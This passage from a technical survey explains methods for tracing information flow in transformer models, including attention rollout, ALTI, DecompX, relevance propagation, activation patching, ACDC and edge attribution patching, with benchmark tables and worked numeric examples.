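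They fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks and compared each version's token scores with gradient-based scores (the gradient of the correct class's score, multiplied by the token's vector). The table gives the average rank correlations. Every row uses rollout to combine the layers.

| Numbers in each layer's matrix | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
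| Weights, equal residual share (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, equal residual share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

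Correcting the residual share helps even with plain attention weights, and using vector lengths helps more. Multiplying the layers together, as rollout does, also helps. On the sentiment task, the correlation for GlobEnc's scores was 0.41 using the last layer alone and 0.77 using rollout.

The collapse after including the first normalisation is odd, because that step makes the calculation more complete. Modarressi and colleagues traced it to a few dimensions in which the learned factors are extreme. The second normalisation tends to shrink the dimensions that the first enlarges, so including only one normalisation distorts the lengths. The researchers offer this explanation as a conjecture, but the collapse itself shows that adding a real component can make a flow map worse.

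These correlations measure only agreement with gradients, which are themselves an uncertain standard. GlobEnc's clear advantage over gradients is its speed in producing a full map of which position draws on which. Computing the maps for all its length-based and weight-based variants on 256 sentences took 5 seconds, while a gradient-based version took about two hours.

### ALTI: distance in place of length

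Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the split into vectors but stopped scoring the vectors by length. They saw that length ignores direction, and that a few extreme dimensions can dominate it because calculating it involves squaring every number. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each vector by how close it is to their sum.

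Let $y$ be the output of the attention block at one position, and let $z_j$ be the part that came from position $j$. This part combines what all the heads copied from $j$ and, if $j$ is the position itself, the residual vector, all after layer normalisation. Apart from constants, the parts add up to $y$. ALTI measures size and distance with the L1 norm, which is the sum of a vector's absolute values, and defines the contribution of $j$ as

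$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k \rVert_1)}$$

If two positions have $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$, the vectors sum to $y = (3, 1)$, which has an L1 norm of 4. The distance from $z_1$ to $y$ is 0 + 1 = 1, so the score for $z_1$ is 4 − 1 = 3. The distance from $z_2$ to $y$ is 3 + 0 = 3, so the score for $z_2$ is 4 − 3 = 1. Dividing each score by the total of the scores, 4, gives contributions of 0.75 and 0.25.

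Vector lengths would give the same result here, since they are 3 and 1. The two measures differ when a vector points partly away from the sum. If $z_1 = (4, 0)$ and $z_2 = (-1, 1)$, the sum is again $(3, 1)$, but the scores are now 2 and 0, whereas lengths would give the second vector 26%. A score of zero is crude, because this vector lowered the sum's first coordinate but also supplied all of its second.

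Doing this for every pair of positions gives one matrix per layer, with rows that add up to 1. ALTI multiplies these matrices as rollout does. It needs no separate correction for the residual connection, because the residual vector is already part of each position's contribution to itself.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores by removing up to half of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and averaging the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall indicates better scores. They then kept only the highest-scoring tokens, so a smaller fall indicates better scores in this second test. The table gives both figures for BERT on short film reviews, longer film reviews and subject–verb agreement. Integrated gradients, one of the gradient methods they tested, averages the gradient at points between a blank input and the real one.

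| | Short reviews: remove / keep | Long reviews: remove / keep | Agreement: remove / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

On short reviews, removing the tokens ALTI selected lowered the probability about four times as much as removing those rollout selected. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa (0.269 for ALTI against 0.076 for rollout), but the gap was smaller for DistilBERT (0.332 against 0.152).

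Since ALTI and rollout combine the layers identically, the gain must come from the numbers in the matrices. A more direct test compared distance with length on the same vectors, using Euclidean measures for both. On short reviews with BERT, the fall was 0.300 with distance and 0.134 with length. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so GlobEnc's collapse without it seems to come from measuring lengths, rather than being a general result of stopping halfway through the layer.

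ALTI measures how much each token contributes to the final vector. It doesn't account for the classifier applied to that vector, so it can't show which tokens support which class.

### Including the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block can strengthen or suppress what the attention heads brought in. ALTI and GlobEnc leave out this effect, but Mohebbi and colleagues' Value Zeroing includes it. To measure how much position $i$ relies on position $j$ in a layer, the method sets $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output at $i$, and takes its cosine distance from the original output (how much the vector's direction has changed). The recomputation runs through the whole layer, so it needs no formula for splitting the feed-forward block's output among positions.

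The queries and keys stay the same. Removing the token's whole vector would change its key, and the softmax would then shift attention from that token to others. The result would combine the effect of losing the token with the effect of a new attention pattern.

Each test sentence had a masked word whose correct form depended on one other word, such as a verb that must agree with its subject. Mohebbi and colleagues combined each method's scores by rollout and compared them with blank-out scores, as Abnar and Zuidema had done. In BERT before fine-tuning, the rank correlation was 0.26 for Value Zeroing, 0.17 for ALTI, −0.01 for GlobEnc and −0.10 for attention weights. After fine-tuning on the task, the correlations were 0.31, 0.19, −0.09 and −0.07, in the same order.

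In one sentence with the plural subject "pictures", the model had to choose between "were" and "is". Blanking out "pictures" removed almost all of its confidence in the right answer, "were". Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" highly, while several gradient methods highlighted "hat", a singular noun that was not the subject, and the attention-based scores highlighted the classification token.

GlobEnc's result here is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.77 in its own paper. The two evaluations used different tasks, and GlobEnc's paper compared its scores with gradients, whereas this one compared them with the effect of blanking out words. Even Value Zeroing's correlation of 0.31 is weak, so its ranking of the tokens agrees only slightly with the ranking from the blank-out test.

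Another weakness of all the methods so far is that they reduce each vector to a single number before combining the layers. Suppose the vector at "office" is the sum of (2, 0) from "office" and (0, 1) from "package". ALTI credits "office" with two-thirds of this vector and "package" with one-third. If a head in the next layer copies only the vector's second number, everything it copies came from "package", but rollout still credits "office" with two-thirds.

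Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the separate vectors through the entire model. At every layer $\ell$, the vector at position $i$ is a sum of pieces, one for each input token $k$:

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Each piece passes through the next layer separately. The heads apply the same attention weights to every piece, the residual connection adds each old piece to its new counterpart, and layer normalisation divides every piece by the same standard deviation. In the example, the "office" piece becomes (0, 0) and the "package" piece stays (0, 1), which is correct.

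The feed-forward block needs an approximation because its activation function is curved. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line from zero to the point on the curve for the unit's actual input. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a unit, its input is 1. GELU, BERT's activation function, turns 1 into about 0.84, so DecompX multiplies both contributions by 0.84, which gives 2.52 and −1.68. These add up to the true output of 0.84, but many other splits would too, which makes the division between the tokens a convention. DecompX also divides the model's constant terms by convention, according to how closely each token's contribution lines up with them.

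DecompX also passes the decomposed vectors through the classifier at the top of the model. This gives each token a positive or negative contribution to every class's score, so the map can show evidence for and against a class. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently did better than gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods on several datasets. However, it needs $n$ vectors at every position, instead of one, for a text of $n$ tokens.

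### Explaining one prediction

DecompX was designed for classifiers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extended ALTI to decoders, to explain the prediction of a chosen next word. Before the final softmax, a language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final vector in the residual stream and a vector for that word. The residual stream is a sum, so the logit is also a sum, and we can split each attention block's contribution to it by position.

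ALTI-Logit then uses ALTI's shares to pass these amounts back to the input words. In the paper's example, the model is about to predict "time", and two positions in one layer add 10 and 4 to that word's logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

Adding up these amounts over the layers gives the word's total. ALTI-Logit keeps the feed-forward blocks' additions to the logit separate because it does not trace them back to words. The method can also explain a choice between two words by using the difference between their logits. When used to explain "has" rather than "have" after a long subject, it highlighted "report", the noun the verb had to agree with.

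On GPT-2 and two other families of decoders, ALTI-Logit matched the grammatically relevant words better than gradients or erasing words one at a time. Ferrando and colleagues also tried a version that skipped the mixing step and assumed that each position still represented its own word. This version did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better when the relevant word was far from the prediction. They didn't include rollout in these tests.

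**Gradient-weighted attention.** A different approach is to keep the attention weights and multiply each by its gradient, which measures how strongly the chosen output would respond to a small change in that weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced the best-known version in 2021. As Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, describe it, the method sets negative gradients to zero and averages over the heads $h$:

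$$A' = \text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A_h)^{+} \odot A_h\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + A'R$$

The matrix $R$ holds the relevance of each input token to each position. It starts as the identity matrix, and the second formula updates it at each layer. Since $R + A'R = (I + A')R$, the update is rollout with $A'$ in place of the averaged attention weights and without halving the sum.

Take the two-token network from the rollout example, whose layers had the weights 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9. Suppose the gradients are 1, 0.5, −1, 1 in layer 1 and 2, −1, 0, 0 in layer 2. (The last two are zero because the prediction uses only the first position.) Multiplying and dropping the negative results gives

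$$A'_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A'_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After layer 1, the first row of $R$ is 1.2 and 0.4. Layer 2 adds the same amounts, making the row 2.4 and 0.8. Token 1 has 75% of the relevance, compared with 52.5% in rollout. Gradients differ between classes, so the method can produce separate maps for "cat" and "dog" from the same picture.

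Cui and colleagues tested keeping the negative gradients in a vision transformer instead of dropping them. In the example, this would change the scores to 2.7 and 0.1. On pictures with two kinds of animal, the scores were positive for the chosen animal and negative for the other, with less noise in the background. The maps were poor on pictures of a single object. Cui and colleagues suggest that when the picture has no clear rival to the object, the negative gradients reflect a mix of all the other classes. Adding a second object to the picture helped. Using the gradients' absolute values produced maps that didn't distinguish between classes. The evidence is all example images, so it gives little indication of how often each version works.

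**Attention attribution.** A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and it can be close to zero for a weight that matters a great deal. Suppose an output rises with an attention weight until the weight reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. At a weight of 0.9 the gradient is zero, so gradient-weighted attention gives it no credit, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Attention attribution, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2020, solves this with integrated gradients. It scales all the attention weights of a layer up from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

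$$\text{Attr}(A_h) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\, dt$$

Here $F$ is the chosen output and $t$ is the fraction of the full weights. In the example, the weight now gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores of a layer's weights add up to the difference between the output with full attention and the output with none. The drawback is that the calculation runs the model with weights that don't add up to 1, which never happens in normal use.

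*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), a recent preprint, applies integrated gradients to a model's layers instead of its input words. It splits the probability of a generated token among the layers, so that the parts add up exactly to the total change. When a small Llama model answered "Hanoi" to a question about the capital of Vietnam, the last layer supplied 0.59 of the probability of the token "anoi". The parts depend on which layers one compares. Nguyen proposes to check them by disabling layers but gives no results yet.

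**Relevance propagation.** Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit as the total relevance and passes it backward through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. If they added 3 and −1, they receive 12 and −4. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for any relevance assigned to the model's constants.

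The first versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers treated the attention weights as fixed, so all the relevance went to the value vectors. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the value vector and the attention weight. The weight's half continues through the softmax to the query and the key. A word can therefore get credit for directing attention to another word, as well as for what a head copied from it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttnLRP beat both rollout and gradient-weighted attention in its original tests.

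### The best method depends on the model

Arras and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP. They used 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and applied each method to the difference between the two verbs' logits. They treated the verb's subject, identified by a grammar parser, as the word each method should rank first. A method scored 1 if it ranked the subject first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives the average scores over sentences that the model got right.

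| | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

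ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, both by wide margins. Simple gradients were competitive on BERT but no better than chance on the larger Llama model. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the rankings changed between model families, since the three families have mostly similar components. One clue is that in their examples from the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the marker at the beginning of the text as well as to the subject. This marker often acts as an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but passes on little information.

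The study also corrected an error in the ALTI-Logit paper's agreement benchmark, which had counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when it belonged to a different verb. With GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on the original benchmark and 0.81 in the new test.

Even when a method ranks the subject highly, most of its positive relevance can fall on other words. The best method on each model placed only about 20% to 40% on the subject. Some of the relevance on other words may be correct. In "many people have", a model could predict the plural verb from "many" alone, but the benchmark would count relevance on "many" as a mistake by the method.

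Arras and colleagues left out rollout because earlier studies had found it inferior and because it doesn't explain a particular prediction. The largest model in their comparison had about 3 billion parameters, so the ranking could change again for larger models.

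## How are the routes behind a single prediction found?

A score for each input word shows where information came from, but not the route it took. If "package" has a high score, a head in the last layer may have copied information from that word directly to the final position. Alternatively, an early head may have moved the information to "delivered", and a later head may have moved it from there to the final position. Telling these cases apart requires the flow graph, cut down from thousands of edges to the few that matter for one prediction.

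There are two ways to decide which edges matter. Attribution methods calculate each edge's contribution from a normal run of the model. Intervention methods change something inside the model and measure how the output responds.

Much of this research uses one test case, indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice. Others carry this information to the final position, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary". Researchers can compare the routes found by later methods with this circuit, although Wang's team found it by hand and may have made mistakes.

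### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace a prediction backward from the output in *Information Flow Routes*. Their graph has two nodes for each position in each layer, one for the residual stream after the attention block and one for the stream after the feed-forward block. The edges are the attention heads' links between positions, the feed-forward blocks, and the residual connections.

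Each node is the sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges. The method scores these vectors with ALTI's distance-based rule, so the scores at a node add up to 1. It scores what each head $h$ copies from each position separately, then adds up the heads' scores for the same pair of positions:

$$e_{i,j} = \sum_h e^{h}_{i,j}$$

When $i$ and $j$ are the same position, the score of the residual connection is added too.

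The search starts at the top of the residual stream at the final position. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes at the other end of those edges, and repeats until it reaches the input. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.04 and that, leaving out the feed-forward blocks, a two-layer model gives the following importances for the sentence about Mary and John.

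| Node | Importance of incoming edges | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| "to" after layer 2 | "to" 0.78, "Mary" 0.15, second "John" 0.05, others 0.02 | "to", "Mary", second "John" |
| "to" after layer 1 | "to" 0.97, others 0.03 | "to" |
| "Mary" after layer 1 | "Mary" 0.98, others 0.02 | "Mary" |
| second "John" after layer 1 | second "John" 0.85, first "John" 0.12, others 0.03 | both |

The graph now contains a direct route from "Mary" and a longer one from the first "John" through the second. Multiplying along the longer route, as rollout does, gives 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006, which is easy to overlook. The search keeps this route because it tests each edge separately, but for the same reason it can also keep an edge that matters a lot to a node that itself matters little.

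The user chooses the threshold, and the paper's experiments use values from 0.01 to 0.04. Ferrando and Voita note that feed-forward blocks usually score higher than attention heads, because the method divides the attention block among its heads but treats the feed-forward block as a single unit.

As with ALTI, the scores from information flow routes don't depend on which word the model predicts. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) gave GPT-2 Small prompts with three different names. Information flow routes assigned one of the names 7.2% of the credit, whether the word to explain was that same name or an unrelated one. The paper's method, UNPACK, assigned it 23.9% when it was the word to explain and 8.7% when the word to explain was unrelated. UNPACK starts from each component's contribution to the logit of the word to explain and passes this credit backward,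 so a word in the prompt can receive negative credit.

### What the routes look like in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head of GPT-2 Small appeared in the routes for IOI prompts. The routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but several other heads appeared almost every time. These extra heads disappeared when the researchers kept only what differed from contrast prompts, which used three different names instead of repeating one. Heads that attend to the previous token belong to the known circuit, yet they were important for both kinds of prompt, so their function is not specific to this task.

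The second test was a greater-than task, in which the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The heads that earlier studies had identified were again among the most important, along with many others.

Because the method needs no contrast prompts, it can also run on ordinary text. On 1,000 web sentences, Llama 2-7B had several heads that drew mainly on the previous token, and almost all of these were by far the most important in their layers. Other important heads joined the pieces of a split word. Some heads that mattered little on web text were highly relevant for computer code, arithmetic or languages other than English.

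Ferrando and Voita also plotted each token's pattern of component importances in two dimensions. Function words such as prepositions formed clusters by part of speech. Content words mostly fell into one large cluster, although verbs stood somewhat apart from nouns. Word class alone is therefore a poor predictor of the route that information takes at a noun, and nouns are the words that most often fill semantic roles.

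The open-source *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws these routes in a web browser. The user enters a text, picks a position and adjusts the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser. Clicking on an attention edge shows which heads are responsible for it, with a map of their attention weights next to a map of their contributions. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most. The tool can also translate any vector in the residual stream into the words it would predict if the model stopped there. In one example, the small model OPT-125m processes a text about a war that began in 1732, and the tool shows a late feed-forward block promoting numbers above 32.

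The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Tufanov and colleagues tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters. They suggest using it to find components that amplify bias, or to check whether a model calculates an answer or has memorised it. The tool only displays contributions, so the user would have to confirm such a finding by intervening in the model.

### Gradient paths in BERT

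*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures routes with gradients. By the chain rule, the effect of a tiny change in an input word is a sum over all the paths to the output, and each path's share is the product of the derivatives along it. If a small change in "farmers" produces a change half as large in a vector in layer 1, and the output changes by 0.4 times as much as that vector, the path's influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The method averages these influences as integrated gradients does.

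A sentence of about ten words has at least 100 billion such paths, too many to list, so the method searches greedily. It finds the position in the first layer that the most influence passes through, fixes that position, and continues with the next layer. It then determines for each step whether the influence went through a particular attention head or the residual (skip) connection.

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the steps on the strongest paths found for each word, about three times the share of attention heads. In one example, the influence of the plural subject "farmers" stayed at its own position until the last layer, where a single head moved it to the verb. The percentage is high partly because one attention step is enough to get from one word to another. In the six-layer model that Lu and colleagues used for their grammar tests, skip connections would make up 83% of a path with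 one attention step and 67% of a path with two. The 75.4% figure covers only the strongest paths, so it doesn't measure how much of all the information takes the skip connections.

To check the paths, Lu and colleagues set every vector outside them to zero. In four agreement tests, the model still chose the right verb form 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 49% to 63% for paths chosen by attention weights and 50% for guessing. However, the gradient search selected paths by their influence in favour of the correct answer, and the test kept only the words that supported it. On two pronoun tests, the reduced model was more accurate than the full one (98% against 83%, and 99% against 73%), probably because the selection had removed misleading words. High accuracy here therefore doesn't prove that the full model relies on the same paths.

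### Changing the model to test a route

Researchers use activation patching to test whether the output would change if one component behaved as it does on a different input. They need two prompts, called clean and corrupted, that differ in the detail under study. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupt the IOI prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. They run the corrupted prompt and save the activations, then run the clean prompt with one saved activation swapped in.

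Suppose that the logit of "Mary" is 3 higher than that of "John" on the clean prompt, and that the two logits are equal on the corrupted one. If replacing one head's output in the clean run with its output from the corrupted run reduces the gap to 1.8, that head has an effect of 1.2. Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, rather than whether it is necessary.

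**Path patching** tests whether a component affects the prediction through a particular later component. The input to a later head is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can replace one term for that head and leave it unchanged elsewhere. If replacing the term everywhere lowers the gap by 1.2, and replacing it only in the name movers' input lowers the gap by 1.0, most of the effect seems to go through the name movers. Wang and colleagues used path patching to establish the links in the IOI circuit.

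**ACDC** (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) asks which small set of connections can do the task without the others. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the full graph $G$ and work from the output back to the input. At each edge, the algorithm replaces the activation with its corrupted version. It removes the edge for good if

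$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H$ is the current graph, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the graph without the edge, and $D$ measures how far a graph's predictions are from the full model's. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and all 68 were already part of the circuit that researchers had found by hand. It tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results varied with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts.

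Testing edges one by one is slow. Ferrando and Voita report that ACDC takes 8 minutes to find a circuit from 50 IOI prompts, while information flow routes take 5 seconds, which is about 100 times faster. They took the ACDC time from its paper instead of rerunning the algorithm, so the two times may come from different hardware.

**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) asks roughly how much patching each edge would change the output, and answers for all the edges at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

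$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the input of $v$. If the output of $u$ changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1) and the gradient is (−0.5, 3), the estimate is (−1)(−0.5) + 0 × 3 = 0.5. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

The estimate fails where the gradient is flat, the same problem that led to attention attribution. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Five blends were enough in practice. They tested how much of GPT-2 Small's performance a circuit kept when corrupted activations replaced everything outside it. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits kept none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG gave a high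 score to an early edge that EAP had missed. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 60%, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP's scores accounted for only about 27% of the variation in real patching scores on another task, and that EAP-IG is generally the strongest automated method on a standard benchmark. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, a newer variant that replaces the gradient with the signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.

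Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in such estimates to non-linear steps later in the network. If $a$ is an activation, $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it and $M$ the measured output, the main error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient of $M$ itself changes around $a$. Take $M = a^2$, with $a$ moving from 1 to 2. The true change is 3, the gradient predicts 2, and the correction adds the missing 1. The size of the correction relative to the estimate, here 0.5, serves as a warning sign, so researchers can correct only the doubtful components. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

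**Attention blocking** tests whether a prediction depends on information passing directly from one position to another. The researcher sets the attention weights between the two positions to zero, in some or all layers, and measures the change in output. Setting the scores to minus infinity before the softmax has a similar effect, but the softmax then redistributes the lost weight among the remaining positions. Blocking needs no second prompt, but it removes everything that would have passed between the positions, and the model may do badly simply because its training included no such gaps.

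Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, find routes from a single forward pass, then check them by blocking the links. They score each link by its attention weight times the length of the value vector, keep the 15 strongest links into the final position, and trace up to four steps back in the same way. On IOI prompts with GPT-2 Small, blocking these links lowered the logit gap by 5.30 on average, compared with 0.13 for random sets of the same size. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern with GPT-2 Medium, the drop was only 1.51, and in 19 of 100 prompts blocking random links had at least as large an effect.

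The chosen links carry far more attention than random ones, so blocking them would do more damage even if the routes were wrong. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge this but did not compare the chosen links with random sets of links that carry the same total attention.

### Contribution and causal effect

An attribution from a forward pass describes what the model added together on that one text. It can't show that the prediction would have changed without a certain edge, because another component might have supplied the same information. An intervention shows an effect, but only relative to the replacement the researcher chose. It can also miss a component that normally matters, because later parts of the model sometimes compensate for the change.

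In at least 95% of cases, UNPACK recovered the three connections checked in the IOI circuit, in agreement with path patching. But it also gave a lot of credit to components in the model's first layer, whether or not the prompt contained the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein think these components act like a constant that the model adds to everything. Only a comparison with matched control prompts revealed this, so attribution may also need a contrast to find what is specific to a task.

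The choice of contrast prompt is a problem. The original study of the greater-than task used contrast prompts in which the first year ended in "01". When Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for such prompts, the greater-than heads were as important as before, perhaps because the model still has to rule out "00". The heads became less important when the year ended in "00". Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the template.

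They ran this comparison on the routes, though, not with patching. A head can contribute equally in two runs but write different information in each, and patching would detect this difference where the routes would miss it. Conmy and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of replacement matters. On two small transformers built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

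Some questions offer no good contrast for patching. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2024) compares how models handle the past tense in English and Chinese. English has pairs such as "walk" and "walked", but a Chinese verb has the same form in both tenses, so matching prompts could not be built. Information flow routes worked for both languages, though they tended to give larger and more generic circuits. On IOI, where both methods could be used, patching and information flow routes led to the same main conclusion, that a small multilingual model used largely the same heads in the two languages. How often each head appeared in the routes had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between IOI and the past-tense task in English.

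*Beyond Patching* (2026) similarly points out that aligned pairs of prompts are much harder to write for natural text and multi-step behaviour than for IOI. A practical compromise is to use attribution to find candidate routes and then intervene on the few that matter to the question.

### Routes in longer outputs and larger models

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next word. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore builds a graph whose nodes are the words of the prompt and the output, weights the edges with an ordinary attribution method, and traces influence back through the generated words to the prompt. Suppose that 0.4 of the influence on an answer comes directly from prompt word A and 0.6 comes from an intermediate result, which is influenced equally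 by A and B. Then A's total influence is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and B's is 0.3. This method resembles rollout, but it traces influence through generated words instead of layers, and it leaves out the heads and layers that connect one word to the next.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses a graph with a separate node for each position at each layer to study the errors models make when they answer questions using retrieved documents.

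Another recent change concerns what a circuit is supposed to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, distinguishes circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a whole task, which researchers find from many examples. The two can differ, since the model may use different components for different prompts. The review also describes a version of edge attribution patching, called PEAP, that extends patching across token positions. This matters for semantic roles, because the same head may carry information about the agent at one position and about the instrument at another. (Other recent graphs use learned features as nodes instead of positions or heads.)

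Most of these methods have been tested mainly on small models. UNPACK's largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and Zhang and Wang's has 9 billion. A method that learns which edges to remove has been run on CodeLlama-13B, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes as 100 times larger than the models that automated circuit searches usually handle.

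## Why did a head attend where it did?

Most methods for tracking flow start from the attention weights the model has already computed. They can show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head gave "Mary" a high weight and "John" a low one. AttnLRP is a partial exception because its scores include a word's effect on where heads attend, but it gives only one score per word. Choosing where to attend is often the hard part of the task. For example, a model that answers a multiple-choice question by copying the letter "B" must first pick out the right option, and a map of what was copied doesn't show that step.

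### The two parts of a head

A head's four learned matrices work in pairs. Let $x_q$ be the vector at the position that receives information and $x_k$ the vector at a position that might supply it. Elhage and colleagues show that the score before the softmax and the vector that the head copies are, apart from scaling,

$$\text{score} = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad \text{copied vector} = W_{OV}\, x_k$$

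where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ combines the query and key matrices and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ combines the output and value matrices. The query-key part determines where the head attends. The output-value part determines what it copies from there.

The two parts work separately, which can cause errors. For example, a head in a one-layer model might attend from "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and copying from "keep" might raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because the head copies the same information from "keep" for both prepositions.

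The separation also makes models easier to analyse. Researchers can run a model once to record its attention patterns, then treat those patterns as fixed, which Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention patterns. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore layer normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. Many later methods rely on freezing.

### How heads combine

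A head can use the output of an earlier head in its values, keys or queries. In V-composition, the later head copies what the earlier head copied. The pair then acts like a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Attention rollout adds up such products. In K-composition and Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys or queries, and so changes where the later head attends.

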